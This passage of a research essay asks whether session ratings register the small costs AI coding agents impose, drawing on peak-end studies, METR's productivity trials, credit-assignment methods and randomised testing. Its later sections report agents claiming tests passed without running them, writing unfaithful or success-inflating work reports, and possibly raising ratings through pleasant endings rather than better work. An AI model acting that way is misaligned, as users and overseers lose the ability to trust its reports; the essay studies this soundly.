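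To make this a fair test, the additional forty minutes in the longest session would have to feel neutral, and everyone would have to finish with an equally good result, because people's impression of their own success had so much influence in the arithmetic task. A separate sample should report their feelings during the session. If they grow more irritated with each interruption, a worse rating afterwards could reflect the stronger irritation rather than the number of interruptions. The experiment would not need to be very large. In Hsu and colleagues' study, ratings of remembered discomfort had a standard deviation of 1.7 on the seven-point scale. Detecting a difference of 0.4 points between two groups would then take roughly

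n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.7² / 0.4² ≈ 280

people in each group.

The researchers could ask half of each group how the session was and the other half how much trouble the interruptions had caused in total. If more interruptions led to worse ratings only on the second question, that would mean people have the information but leave it out of an ordinary rating, and a developer could get it by changing the question. Other participants could do two sessions with different numbers of interruptions and choose which to repeat. If they avoided the one with more interruptions, even though people who did only one session rated both kinds the same, then comparing two agents would reveal trouble that doesn't show up in ratings of single sessions.

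## Do people remember small costs when they use software and AI assistants?

Researchers who study how people use computers have looked for the same memory patterns in software use, but their results are less consistent than those of the experiments on pain and mental effort.

### Effort during a software test

Hassenzahl and Sandweg (2004), in *From Mental Effort to Perceived Usability*, had 21 people, most of them hearing specialists, complete tasks in a two-hour test of software for adjusting hearing aids. After each task, they rated its mental effort from 0 to 150. At the end, they rated the software on seven scales, such as "cumbersome – efficient", and the researchers averaged these ratings into a usability score.

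The effort of the last task in the analysis correlated most strongly with this score, at −0.49, so people who had just worked hard tended to find the software less usable. The average effort over all seven tasks correlated with the score at −0.42, or −0.36 without the last task. Hassenzahl and Sandweg concluded that usability ratings mainly reflect the most recent part of a session.

That is a strong conclusion from little data. The researchers removed two participants who had inflated the correlations, and with the remaining 19, a measured correlation of −0.49 is compatible with a true value from about −0.05 to −0.77. The "last" task was also the second-to-last, because the researchers left out the final effort rating. Participants knew it was the final one, so the researchers thought they might have been rating more than the task they had just finished.

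The participants also gave two quick usability ratings after every task. The best predictor of average effort combined the final usability score with how much these quick ratings varied during the session, and it explained about 38% of the differences between people. If this held up in a larger sample, a few questions during a session could capture information that a final rating misses.

In *Peak-End Effects for Subjective Mental Workload Ratings*, Peterson and Kozhokar (2017) ran a cleaner test by giving people the same three tasks in different orders. When the hardest task came last, people rated the whole session as more mentally demanding and effortful. Their overall workload scores were also higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

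### Sliders, games and dragging squares

In *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference*, Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin (2017) describe two earlier tests of the peak-end rule. In one, people filled in forms by setting 25 sliders spread over five screens. The researchers moved sliders between screens to make the peak, the ending or both easier or harder, and people chose which series they would rather repeat. Their choices followed the rule only in the third condition, where both changed. The other study varied the difficulty of computer games and found the predicted preference in one of eight conditions. Eight independent tests at the 5% level have about a one in three chance of producing at least one such result even if no effect exists.

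In their own experiments, Cockburn and colleagues had students drag a black square onto a target. In easy tasks, the square snapped to an invisible grid that lined up with the target. In difficult tasks, the grid did not line up, so the student had to drop the square and pick it up again while holding down a key. Each student completed two series with the same tasks in a different order, then chose one to repeat. Among 46 students, 63% preferred the series with the better ending, not enough to rule out chance.

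The second experiment had 73 students and made the difficult tasks more annoying. Each series contained twelve ordinary tasks and either four easy or four difficult ones. About half the students compared series that contained easy tasks, and the rest compared series that contained difficult ones.

| What it tests | Series expected to win | Alternative | Chose the expected series |
|---|---|---|---|
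| Ending | Easy tasks at the end | Easy tasks at the start | 68% |
| Ending | Easy tasks at the end | Easy tasks in the middle | 81% |
| Ending | Difficult tasks at the start | Difficult tasks at the end | 74% |
| Ending | Difficult tasks in the middle | Difficult tasks at the end | 60% |
| Beginning | Easy tasks at the start | Easy tasks in the middle | 51% |
| Beginning | Difficult tasks in the middle | Difficult tasks at the start | 37% |

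Endings had a clear effect in three of the four comparisons, and beginnings had none that the experiment could detect.

The effect of a good ending may fade quickly. Students did two series of tasks, one with easy tasks at the start and one with easy tasks at the end. When the series with the easy ending came second, 94% preferred it. When it came first, only 42% did, although the other series had taken less than half a minute. The order of the two series made no such difference when the tasks were difficult. If the effect fades this fast in longer sessions too, a pleasant final message would influence a survey shown immediately more than a decision the user makes the next week.

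We can learn little from these comparisons about whether people overlook many small inconveniences, because both series contained the same tasks and took about the same time. Cockburn and colleagues ran more relevant comparisons beforehand, to check that the difficult tasks were unpleasant. In the second experiment, eight difficult tasks took 34.9 seconds and eight ordinary ones took 14.3, and 95% of students preferred the ordinary ones. People evidently notice when every step takes more work, but they may not add up the steps, since someone who remembers only the average step would make the same choice.

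In the equivalent check in the first experiment, 28% of students chose to repeat the difficult series, even though it took 61% longer than the ordinary one. In the difficult series, the square first jumped close to the target, and the student then had to correct its position by hand. Cockburn and colleagues suspect that people enjoyed getting almost there so quickly. In the second experiment, the square jumped away from the target instead, and only 5% chose the difficult series. A coding agent that writes a nearly correct program in two minutes and leaves the user to spend an hour correcting it may have a similar appeal.

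### Searching the web and learning words

Searching for something complicated is more like working with an assistant, because people read the results, revise the query and try again. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019), a laboratory study of such searches, found that people's satisfaction with a whole session was most closely related to the last query. This fits the experiments on endings. But the last query is often the one that finds the answer, or the one after which the searcher gives up, so people may have been rating their success rather than forgetting the earlier queries.

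*Understanding and Predicting Graded Search Satisfaction* (Jiang, Awadallah and colleagues, 2015) used 476 search sessions from Bing's logs. Three paid annotators scored the results of every query from 0 to 2 and rated how satisfying each whole session was from 1 to 5. Satisfaction correlated only weakly with the number of queries (−0.24) and with the total of the query scores (0.27). Its correlation with the average score per query was 0.77.

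Suppose one searcher collects four points' worth of useful results in two queries, and another needs four queries to collect the same amount. They average 2 and 1 points per query, so a rating that follows the average would penalise the wasted queries. This is encouraging for session ratings of coding agents, where the user usually has a fixed goal and extra turns add no benefit. But the annotators could see the whole session and hadn't done the searching themselves, so the study shows how people judge a record of someone else's effort. They had also just scored each query, which may have prompted them to average.

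Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, randomly assigned 32 students to learn either four or eight English words in a vocabulary app. The longer task took 115 seconds on average and the shorter one 61 seconds. Afterwards, the students rated how pleasant the experience had been on a nine-point scale, and the average was 6.7 for the longer task and 7.0 for the shorter one. With 16 students in each group, the true difference could be more than a point, so the experiment can't rule out a considerable effect of length. Most students also enjoyed the task, so the extra time wasn't obviously a cost to them.

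The average of the peak and the end predicted the overall rating much better (a correlation of 0.76) than the average of all pages did (0.31). However, the students rated the pages afterward, while watching a recording of their session, so these ratings are also partly memories, as in the study of the virtual-reality film.

In a second experiment, Xie and Li gave 56 students the eight-word task and changed only the appearance of two pages, the one announcing that the task was complete and the final check-in page. Warmer colours and a cartoon figure on either page raised the overall rating from 1.6 to at least 2.6, on a scale from −4 to 4. Decorating both pages raised it to 2.9, which was not significantly better than decorating one. Every group did the same work to learn the same words, so a soothing final message from a coding agent might also raise its ratings without any improvement in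 its work.

### Developers who believed AI had saved them time

The most striking evidence about AI assistants comes from a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which involved 16 programmers who worked on large, publicly available software projects. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years.

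The developers listed real tasks that they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided, mostly by simulated coin flip, whether the developer could use AI on that task. Developers with permission could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time. Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, the researchers measured

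S = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. They adjusted for each task's forecast difficulty, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

| Who estimated, and when | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, before seeing results | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, before seeing results | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
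| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, but it had actually increased the time to 119 minutes. Their belief had barely changed over many hours of experience.

The tools are now long out of date, so the 19% figure is a poor guide to how much time AI adds or saves for a programmer today. The 39-minute gap between believed and measured time matters more here, because it shows how badly people can judge the time they spend with an assistant, even when asked specifically about it. It also casts doubt on surveys such as the one in which 69% of developers felt that AI saved them time on common tasks.

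Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. Its output was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer reported wasting at least an hour on a task with AI before deleting the result and doing the work by hand.

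The remaining reason is the developers' optimism. They were free to work without AI and could have avoided most of the slowdown by doing so whenever the tools slowed them down, but they apparently didn't notice when that was happening.

### Forgotten minutes, optimism or easier work

One possible explanation for the gap is that developers forget small delays and chores. On 44 recorded tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. This time comes in short stretches, which they could easily forget when forming an overall impression.

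They are too few to explain the whole gap, though. In the 119-minute example, 13% of the time is about 15 minutes. A developer who forgot all of it would remember the task as taking 104 minutes, which is still longer than without AI and far from 80. Prompting and idle time would account for more of the gap, but the developer would have to forget a third of the task to arrive at 80.

The developers also reported how long each task took as they went along. Where screen recordings were available, these reports showed a 24% slowdown and the recordings showed 25%. The developers were therefore accurate about individual tasks but wrong about how working with AI compared with working without it. Nobody did the same task both ways, so a developer could remember exactly how long a task had taken with AI and still overestimate how long it would have taken by hand.

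Optimism could cause this mistake even if the developers forgot nothing. The economists and machine learning experts had no sessions to remember, and they overestimated the benefit even more than the developers did. The developers also held most of their error before they started. But optimism alone doesn't explain why the error persisted after they had done the tasks. In principle, a developer could have compared their recorded times for the two kinds of task and noticed that AI wasn't helping, although tasks vary so much in difficulty that the pattern would have been hard to see.

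Another explanation is that working with AI took less effort, and developers mistook ease for speed. One said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", and another hadn't really thought about some of the problems, but a third noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that so many would have done so only because they misjudged their speed. If AI made the work easier, a good rating could be justified, even from someone who misjudged the time.

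The trial can't separate these explanations. The developers rated the effort of each task from 1 to 5, but no one asked them how the work felt while they were doing it. They gave their overall estimate at the end of the study, and the exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after the last task. By then, forgetting, a general belief in AI and a pleasant memory of easier work could each have led to the same answer.

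### METR's second attempt

METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. METR calls the first figure "a speedup of -18%", but it means less time. The 95% confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out no effect or a small slowdown.

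METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks for which AI probably saves the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more developers.

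METR thinks the true time savings are probably larger than its estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The new figures don't show how far developers' beliefs about their time savings still differ from the measured savings. Some developers report very large savings, but METR warns, based on its first trial, that such reports can be quite unreliable.

Agents also make it harder to say what counts as time spent. Several developers had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something else while the agent was running. These users might be right to leave the waiting out of a later rating.

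### Following the same agent users from the session to the rating

None of these studies collected reports during the session, logged time and later ratings from the same people using an agent. Hassenzahl and Sandweg compared reports made during the work with later ratings, but did not relate either to time. Becker and colleagues had time data and later estimates, but no reports made during the work.

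An experiment could collect all three while people do their own work. At a few randomly chosen turns, users would report in the agent's interface how effortful or annoying the last few minutes had been. Software would log reading, waiting and typing as well as it could, along with the corrections that companies already count. After the session, users would rate it and estimate how long it had taken and how long the same task would have taken without the agent. The researchers would ask again a few weeks later. The answers would differ depending on which of the possible explanations for METR's gap is right.

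| What happens | Reports during the session | Estimated time with the agent | Estimated time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People forget small costs | Show the burden | Too low | About right |
| People are too optimistic about AI | Show the burden | About right | Too high |
| People mistake ease for speed | Show little effort | Too low | About right |

Checking the last column would require some people to do tasks by hand, which METR's volunteers increasingly refuse to do. METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone a fixed task. To check the other columns, researchers could give everyone an agent and randomly vary only how often it asks for confirmation or how long its reports are. Users would then have little reason to drop out or hold back tasks.

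The main test would be whether the number of small costs affects the rating once the researchers account for the average of the reports during the session. If the remaining correlation were 0.1, detecting it with the same error rates as before would take roughly

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.1)² ≈ 780

independent sessions. Several sessions from the same person would count for less, because some people give higher ratings than others whatever happens. Half the users should receive no questions during the session, since being asked repeatedly about annoyances could make people remember them.

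## Can a session score show which behaviour to change?

Even if users' ratings reflected every small problem, the company behind the agent would still have only one number for the whole session. Suppose a user rates a 40-turn session 2 out of 10. The cause could be the recaps, the forbidden library or a project that was already a mess. Hard tasks also get worse scores than easy ones, even when the agent behaves equally well.

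Most research on this credit assignment problem concerns agents that work without a user. It divides a run into steps, each made up of a model output and a tool result, so a single user turn can contain many steps.

### Luck, circumstances and the response itself

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, split the difference between one session's score and the average score into three parts:

R − μ = (R − Q) + (Q − V) + (V − μ)

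R is the session's score, and μ is the average score over all sessions. V is the average score of sessions that reach the same point, just before a given response, and Q is the average score of those sessions in which the agent then gives that response. Only Q − V measures the response. R − Q comes from luck in later turns, and V − μ comes from the situation the agent was already in.

Suppose sessions average 6 points, but those that reach a certain point in a difficult task average only 3. At that point, the agent asks a good question, which raises the expected score to 4. Then a server fails and the user gives the session a 2. The score is 4 points below average, made up of −3 for the situation, +1 for the question and −2 for bad luck. Training on the −4 would discourage the agent from asking good questions.

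Long sessions make this worse. If 40 turns contribute equally and independently to the score, the correlation between each turn's contribution and the total is only 1/√40, or about 0.16. With normally distributed contributions, a helpful turn would fall in a below-average session about 45% of the time. Averaging scores can show which responses help, but only over many sessions.

### Dividing the score among the turns

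One remedy treats the session's score as a sum of turn scores. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) uses the formula

R ≈ r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)

and trains a model to find turn scores that fit many conversations at once. A single session of 40 turns gives one equation with 40 unknowns, so the method depends on similar replies turning up in sessions with different scores.

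*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses a language model to divide up the session score. The researchers used recorded video conversations that lasted 31 minutes on average, after which participants rated how positive they had felt. OpenAI's o3-mini read each transcript and divided the final rating among one speaker's remarks, so that the parts added up to the total. The researchers then trained a smaller reward model to predict the parts.

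The predicted scores for individual remarks added up to the real ratings with a mean squared error of 25, compared with 172 for the best older method. But these scores were no higher for remarks that had made the listener look happy than for other remarks. The difference was −0.001 with text alone and 0.012 when o3-mini also received descriptions of the listener's face and voice, still far below the 0.256 of a reward model trained directly on facial expressions. The scores can therefore add up well and still credit the wrong remarks. A company that has only the text of a coding session would have the same difficulty.

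A sum is also a poor model of ratings that people give from memory. Suppose users remember the average annoyance per turn, and give −4 to both a 20-turn session and a 40-turn session with the same average. Dividing each rating by the number of turns gives −0.2 per turn for the short session and −0.1 for the long one, so each turn of the long session looks half as bad, even though it was just as annoying and the user endured more annoyance overall.

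*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answer to each task, which is better information than a rating. Its agent searches a collection of documents to answer a question. After each tool call, a fixed copy of the original model estimates how predictable the correct answer has become, which gives a remaining gap d. A step that reduces the gap from d to d′ earns log(d/d′). Halving any gap therefore earns 0.69, and a search that leaves the gap unchanged earns 0.

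Training on the final result alone raised a small model's average on four search benchmarks from 13.4 to 29.5, and adding the step scores raised it to 34.0. For a larger model, the three averages were 16.7, 32.5 and 38.1. These results come from single training runs, but they suggest that a model can learn a lot from a final score even without credit for individual steps, at least when a program can check the answer.

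The time and effort a user spends on a session can't be compared with a correct answer. A recap that repeats known facts leaves the answer as predictable as before, so it would score 0 under this method, and the agent would not be penalized for the time the user spends reading it.

### Replaying a session from the same point

Gao and colleagues' REFUEL avoided part of the problem by comparing two continuations of the same conversation. Newer methods make this kind of comparison for agents that use tools. RTPO starts at the last step of a run, generates several alternatives from the same state, trains on them and then moves back one step. All the alternatives have the same past, so the part of the score that reflects the situation, V − μ, cancels when they are compared. In Li and colleagues' experiments, RTPO's results were 21.5% better than those of methods that give the whole run one score,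 and 10.8% better than those of methods that already scored turns.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also trains agents on runs that share a beginning. These agents did better, with fewer runs, than agents trained on independent runs. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) makes the comparison more specific by adding a second branch when the agent reaches a state where an earlier successful run took a different action. The new branch starts with that action, and the agent continues from there.

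A fair replay has to restore everything that could affect the result. Zhang's survey of 69 papers, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), points out that feeding the same text back into a model does not restore the files and programs the agent was working with. Zhang also proves that someone with only the logs may be unable to tell whether an action helped or did harm.

To apply the proof to recaps, suppose the agent writes them only when the user seems confused, which is in half of its sessions, and every session succeeds. Perhaps the confused users would have failed without recaps, in which case recaps raise the success rate. Or perhaps they would have succeeded anyway, while recaps would have distracted the other users and made them fail. Both cases produce the same logs, so more logs of the same kind would not show which one is true.

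A company can restore a project's files for a second attempt, but the user has already read the first recap, so that attempt would again need a simulated user.

### Asking a language model to find the costly turn

Giving a language model the whole log and asking where things went wrong takes far fewer resources. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested such judges on 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. Each run had 30 steps, with an error deliberately introduced at one of them. GPT-4.1 found the right step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. Random guessing would find it in about 3%. Another collection included 55 agent failures that arose without outside interference, and GPT-4.1 identified the first faulty turn in 54.5% of these.

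Small models trained as judges on labelled examples scored at least 99.7% on the text games, but they did so by using a shortcut. The method of inserting errors left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so a judge could locate the error by finding where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9.

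Habits that waste a little time in every turn are probably harder to find than errors. A recap, for example, is not a mistake in itself, and a judge has to compare it with earlier turns to see that it is redundant. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitors a live ordering agent for food and drink businesses in South-East Asia. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that human reviewers confirmed. It detected replies in the wrong language, but missed problems that required keeping track of the conversation, such as what was in the customer's cart.

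When a company already knows about a problem, a simple rule can replace the judge. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) trains sales agents with a reward for the whole session and separate turn rewards that penalise repetition and excessive length. The rule identifies exactly where the problem occurs, but doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

### Closing reports

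Final scores can also give too much credit to the last step and too little to important earlier ones, as *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) warns. When the score is a user's rating, this imbalance can start before any training, because the ending may influence the rating. Some developers deliberately reward the ending. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), a simulated customer scores the conversation by whether the agent solved the problem and by the customer's final emotional state. An agent could improve this score by calming a customer it had needlessly annoyed.

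A coding session usually ends with a report that the agent writes about its own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 sessions from *SWE-chat*. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it just had to list types of action, such as reading or editing a file.

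An agent can reasonably leave details out of a report on 59 actions, since users don't want to read about every one, but they need to be able to rely on what it includes. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. About a third of all claims were about outcomes like this, which are also the hardest to check against a log.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. Simple text matching could not settle these claims, so the support rate for all claims is probably higher. A language model judging the same 99 claims found support for 66, so the researchers drew no conclusion from its verdicts on the full dataset. Companies that use model judges to assign credit should expect similar leniency.

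The reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the user later had to change the agent's code. They matched the log when the agent had followed its plan, but the further it had strayed, the more they resembled the abandoned plan. A user could therefore give a session a high rating after reading an inaccurate report of it.

How often agents report their work badly depends on the product. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) checked whether agents claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or said almost nothing about their edits. Gemini CLI had one of these faults in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the 14 configurations had none. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported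 after users challenged them, and 69.3% of these overstated the task's success.

A better report can save the user work. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked language models 4,799 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. Models that had read only the agent's reports answered 52.0% correctly, compared with 92.7% for models that had the full record. In 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the final fix, the gap was still 34.8 percentage points.

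When asked, the agents could answer 93.6% of the questions, so they had the information but left it out of their reports. Often they mentioned the subject in too little detail to be useful. Rewriting the reports at the same total length, with access to the full record, raised the share of correct answers by about eight percentage points. If human readers benefit as much, users would have less to look up without having more to read.

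### Spending computation on peaks and endings

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Alignment in Time*, propose to use the peak-end rule deliberately. Their system, APEMO, runs alongside an agent and leaves the model unchanged. It looks for signs of trouble, such as repetition or drifting off the subject, and moves computation from routine turns to bad moments and the ending. It measures the quality of a session of T turns by

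Q = a × (quality of the best turn) + b × (average quality of the last two turns)

where a and b are weights. Its overall objective also rewards the estimated chance that the user would return, and subtracts accumulated frustration and the cost of the computation.

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and an eight-turn session has a quality of 6 in every turn except the fourth, where it is 2. Q is 6. Raising the fourth turn to 6 leaves Q unchanged, because the best turn and the ending are the same as before. Raising the last two turns from 6 to 8 increases Q to 8. Repairing the fourth turn would affect the session score only through the frustration term, so whether the score favours that repair or a better ending depends on the weights.

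In runs of eight turns, APEMO scored 14.5% higher on quality than a simpler scheduler that also followed the peak-end rule, and cost 6.3% more. Shi and DiFranzo used very small models, with one to two billion parameters, and no human participants. The results show that a scheduler can raise a score that favours peaks and endings, but nobody has tested whether users would save time or remember the sessions more fondly.

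Whether a better ending repairs the session depends on how the agent uses the extra computation. In the download button example, the agent could open the finished file, notice the wrong dates and fix them before the user sees them. It could also leave the code alone and list which tests it ran and which it didn't, so that checking takes three minutes instead of eight. Or it could write a warm summary that takes 20 seconds to read. All three might raise the rating by the same amount, but only the first two help the user.

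Moving computation to the end of a session can also make the other replies worse. If 38 routine replies each take five seconds longer to read because the agent revised them less, the user loses 190 seconds, which is more than an ending that saves one minute of checking would recover. Fixing a bad peak is usually safer because it spares the user a mistake.

### Switching one behaviour on or off at random

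A company can avoid most of these problems by changing one behaviour at random and measuring the user's time. When a session begins, the software flips a coin to decide whether the agent will write recaps. Everything else stays the same. The effect of recaps is then

effect = average user minutes with recaps − average user minutes without

The two groups differ systematically only in the recaps, so nobody has to work out which turn caused what. Difficult tasks and impatient users end up in both groups about equally often. The measured effect of the recaps includes consequences in later turns, such as questions that a recap prevented. Because the result is based on how long people spend, a pleasant ending can't improve it unless it changes that time.

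The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose recaps cost users two minutes per session, and session times have a standard deviation of 30 minutes because some tasks are so much longer than others. With the same error rates as before, the number of sessions needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² / 2² ≈ 3,500

This is a lot for a university laboratory but little for a large company. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The two groups together would equal less than 2% of those sessions.

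Detecting a saving of one minute would take about 14,000 sessions per group. The company can reduce the number of sessions it needs by predicting each session's length from the opening request and the user's earlier sessions. If the prediction correlates with the actual time at 0.6, the company needs only 64% as many sessions, or about 2,300 per group for the two-minute effect. It can also test recaps, report length and confirmation requests in the same sessions by randomizing each one separately, as long as their effects don't depend much on one another.

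Two problems could make the effect harder to detect. Sessions with only one user message can't contain a redundant recap. The company can leave them out without biasing the comparison by flipping the coin only when the user sends a second message. The agent may also ignore the instruction. If it still writes recaps in 40% of the replies where it shouldn't, the measured effect shrinks to 60% of its true size, and the company needs almost three times as many sessions to detect it.

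Switching versions between sessions also makes the agent inconsistent for daily users, who may never learn to skip the recaps. To measure the effect once users are accustomed to a version, the company would have to assign each user to one version for several weeks. With ten sessions per user and a correlation of 0.2 between one user's sessions, the required number of sessions rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Each group would then need nearly 10,000 sessions, or about 1,000 users.

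Some behaviours are unsuitable for this test. For example, a company should not randomly switch off warnings about deleted files for people doing real work. It could test that with paid testers on a disposable project, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

### Measuring time and effort

Active user minutes are harder to log than total time. The software can record when the agent's window is in front, when the user scrolls or types, and when the agent is working, but it can't separate reading from breaks. This matters less in a randomized comparison than in a single log, because people take breaks in both groups. The breaks add noise, but they bias the result only if recaps change how often people take them.

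A shorter session is not always better, since a user without recaps may save two minutes by overlooking a mistake. The company should also count corrections during the session, and check a week later whether the code is still in place and whether anyone had to fix it. If recaps take two minutes but prevent a half-hour repair in one session out of ten, they save an average of one minute per session.

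Minutes also don't measure how tiring the work was. To measure that, the company can ask a small sample of users at two random moments how much effort the last few minutes took, on a scale from 1 to 7, and then ask them to rate the whole session afterwards. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1.7, as in the arithmetic experiment, detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes about 1,100 users in each group, each answering for one session. Asking in one session out of 20 would keep the burden low, but the experiment would then need about 22,000 sessions per group even if everyone answered.

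The two kinds of answer are most informative together. If recaps make sessions longer and more tiring but the later ratings stay the same, users have forgotten a real burden, and the company should remove the recaps anyway. If sessions take longer but feel easier, some users may prefer the recaps, and the company could make them optional. The same method can test a polished closing report. If the report shortens checking or reduces repairs in the following week, it has improved the session, but if it only raises the rating, it has just changed how users remember the session.

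Each measure misses something, and most of them take something from the user as well:

| Measure | User costs it catches | User costs it tends to miss | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of one response | Wrong or unpleasant answers | Costs that repeat or come later | None with paid raters; a few seconds if users rate |
| Rating of the session | Failed tasks, very bad moments | The number of small costs | One interruption |
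| Corrections and discarded work | Correcting, repeating instructions | Reading, waiting, giving up | No time, but a record of the session |
| Active minutes | Reading, answering, checking | How tiring each minute is | No time, but closer monitoring |
| Questions during the session | Effort and annoyance | Mistakes that nobody has noticed yet | Several interruptions |
| Repairs in the following week | Mistakes found later | Reading and waiting | No time, but longer monitoring |

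### From a tested behaviour to training

A random switch works only for behaviours that someone has thought of testing, but weaker methods of assigning credit can suggest more. A judge that finds the faulty step little more than half the time is too inaccurate to train an agent on, but it can read thousands of logs and list habits that often appear in bad sessions. The company can then test the most common ones, and a wrong suggestion wastes one experiment instead of producing a badly trained model.

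The company can also use the result to set a penalty for recaps, measured in the user's time. If the 20 recaps in a session take two minutes of that time, each takes six seconds on average, and the company can lower the reward for a reply with a recap by that amount. A more careful version would penalize only the later recaps, since the first may well be useful. Setting that penalty would require a third group of sessions in which the agent writes only one recap.

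After training, the company would have to compare the new agent with the old one, again assigning them at random and measuring the difference in minutes. An agent penalized for recaps could move the same text into the body of its replies, much as Cursor's Composer learned to ask questions when edits became risky.
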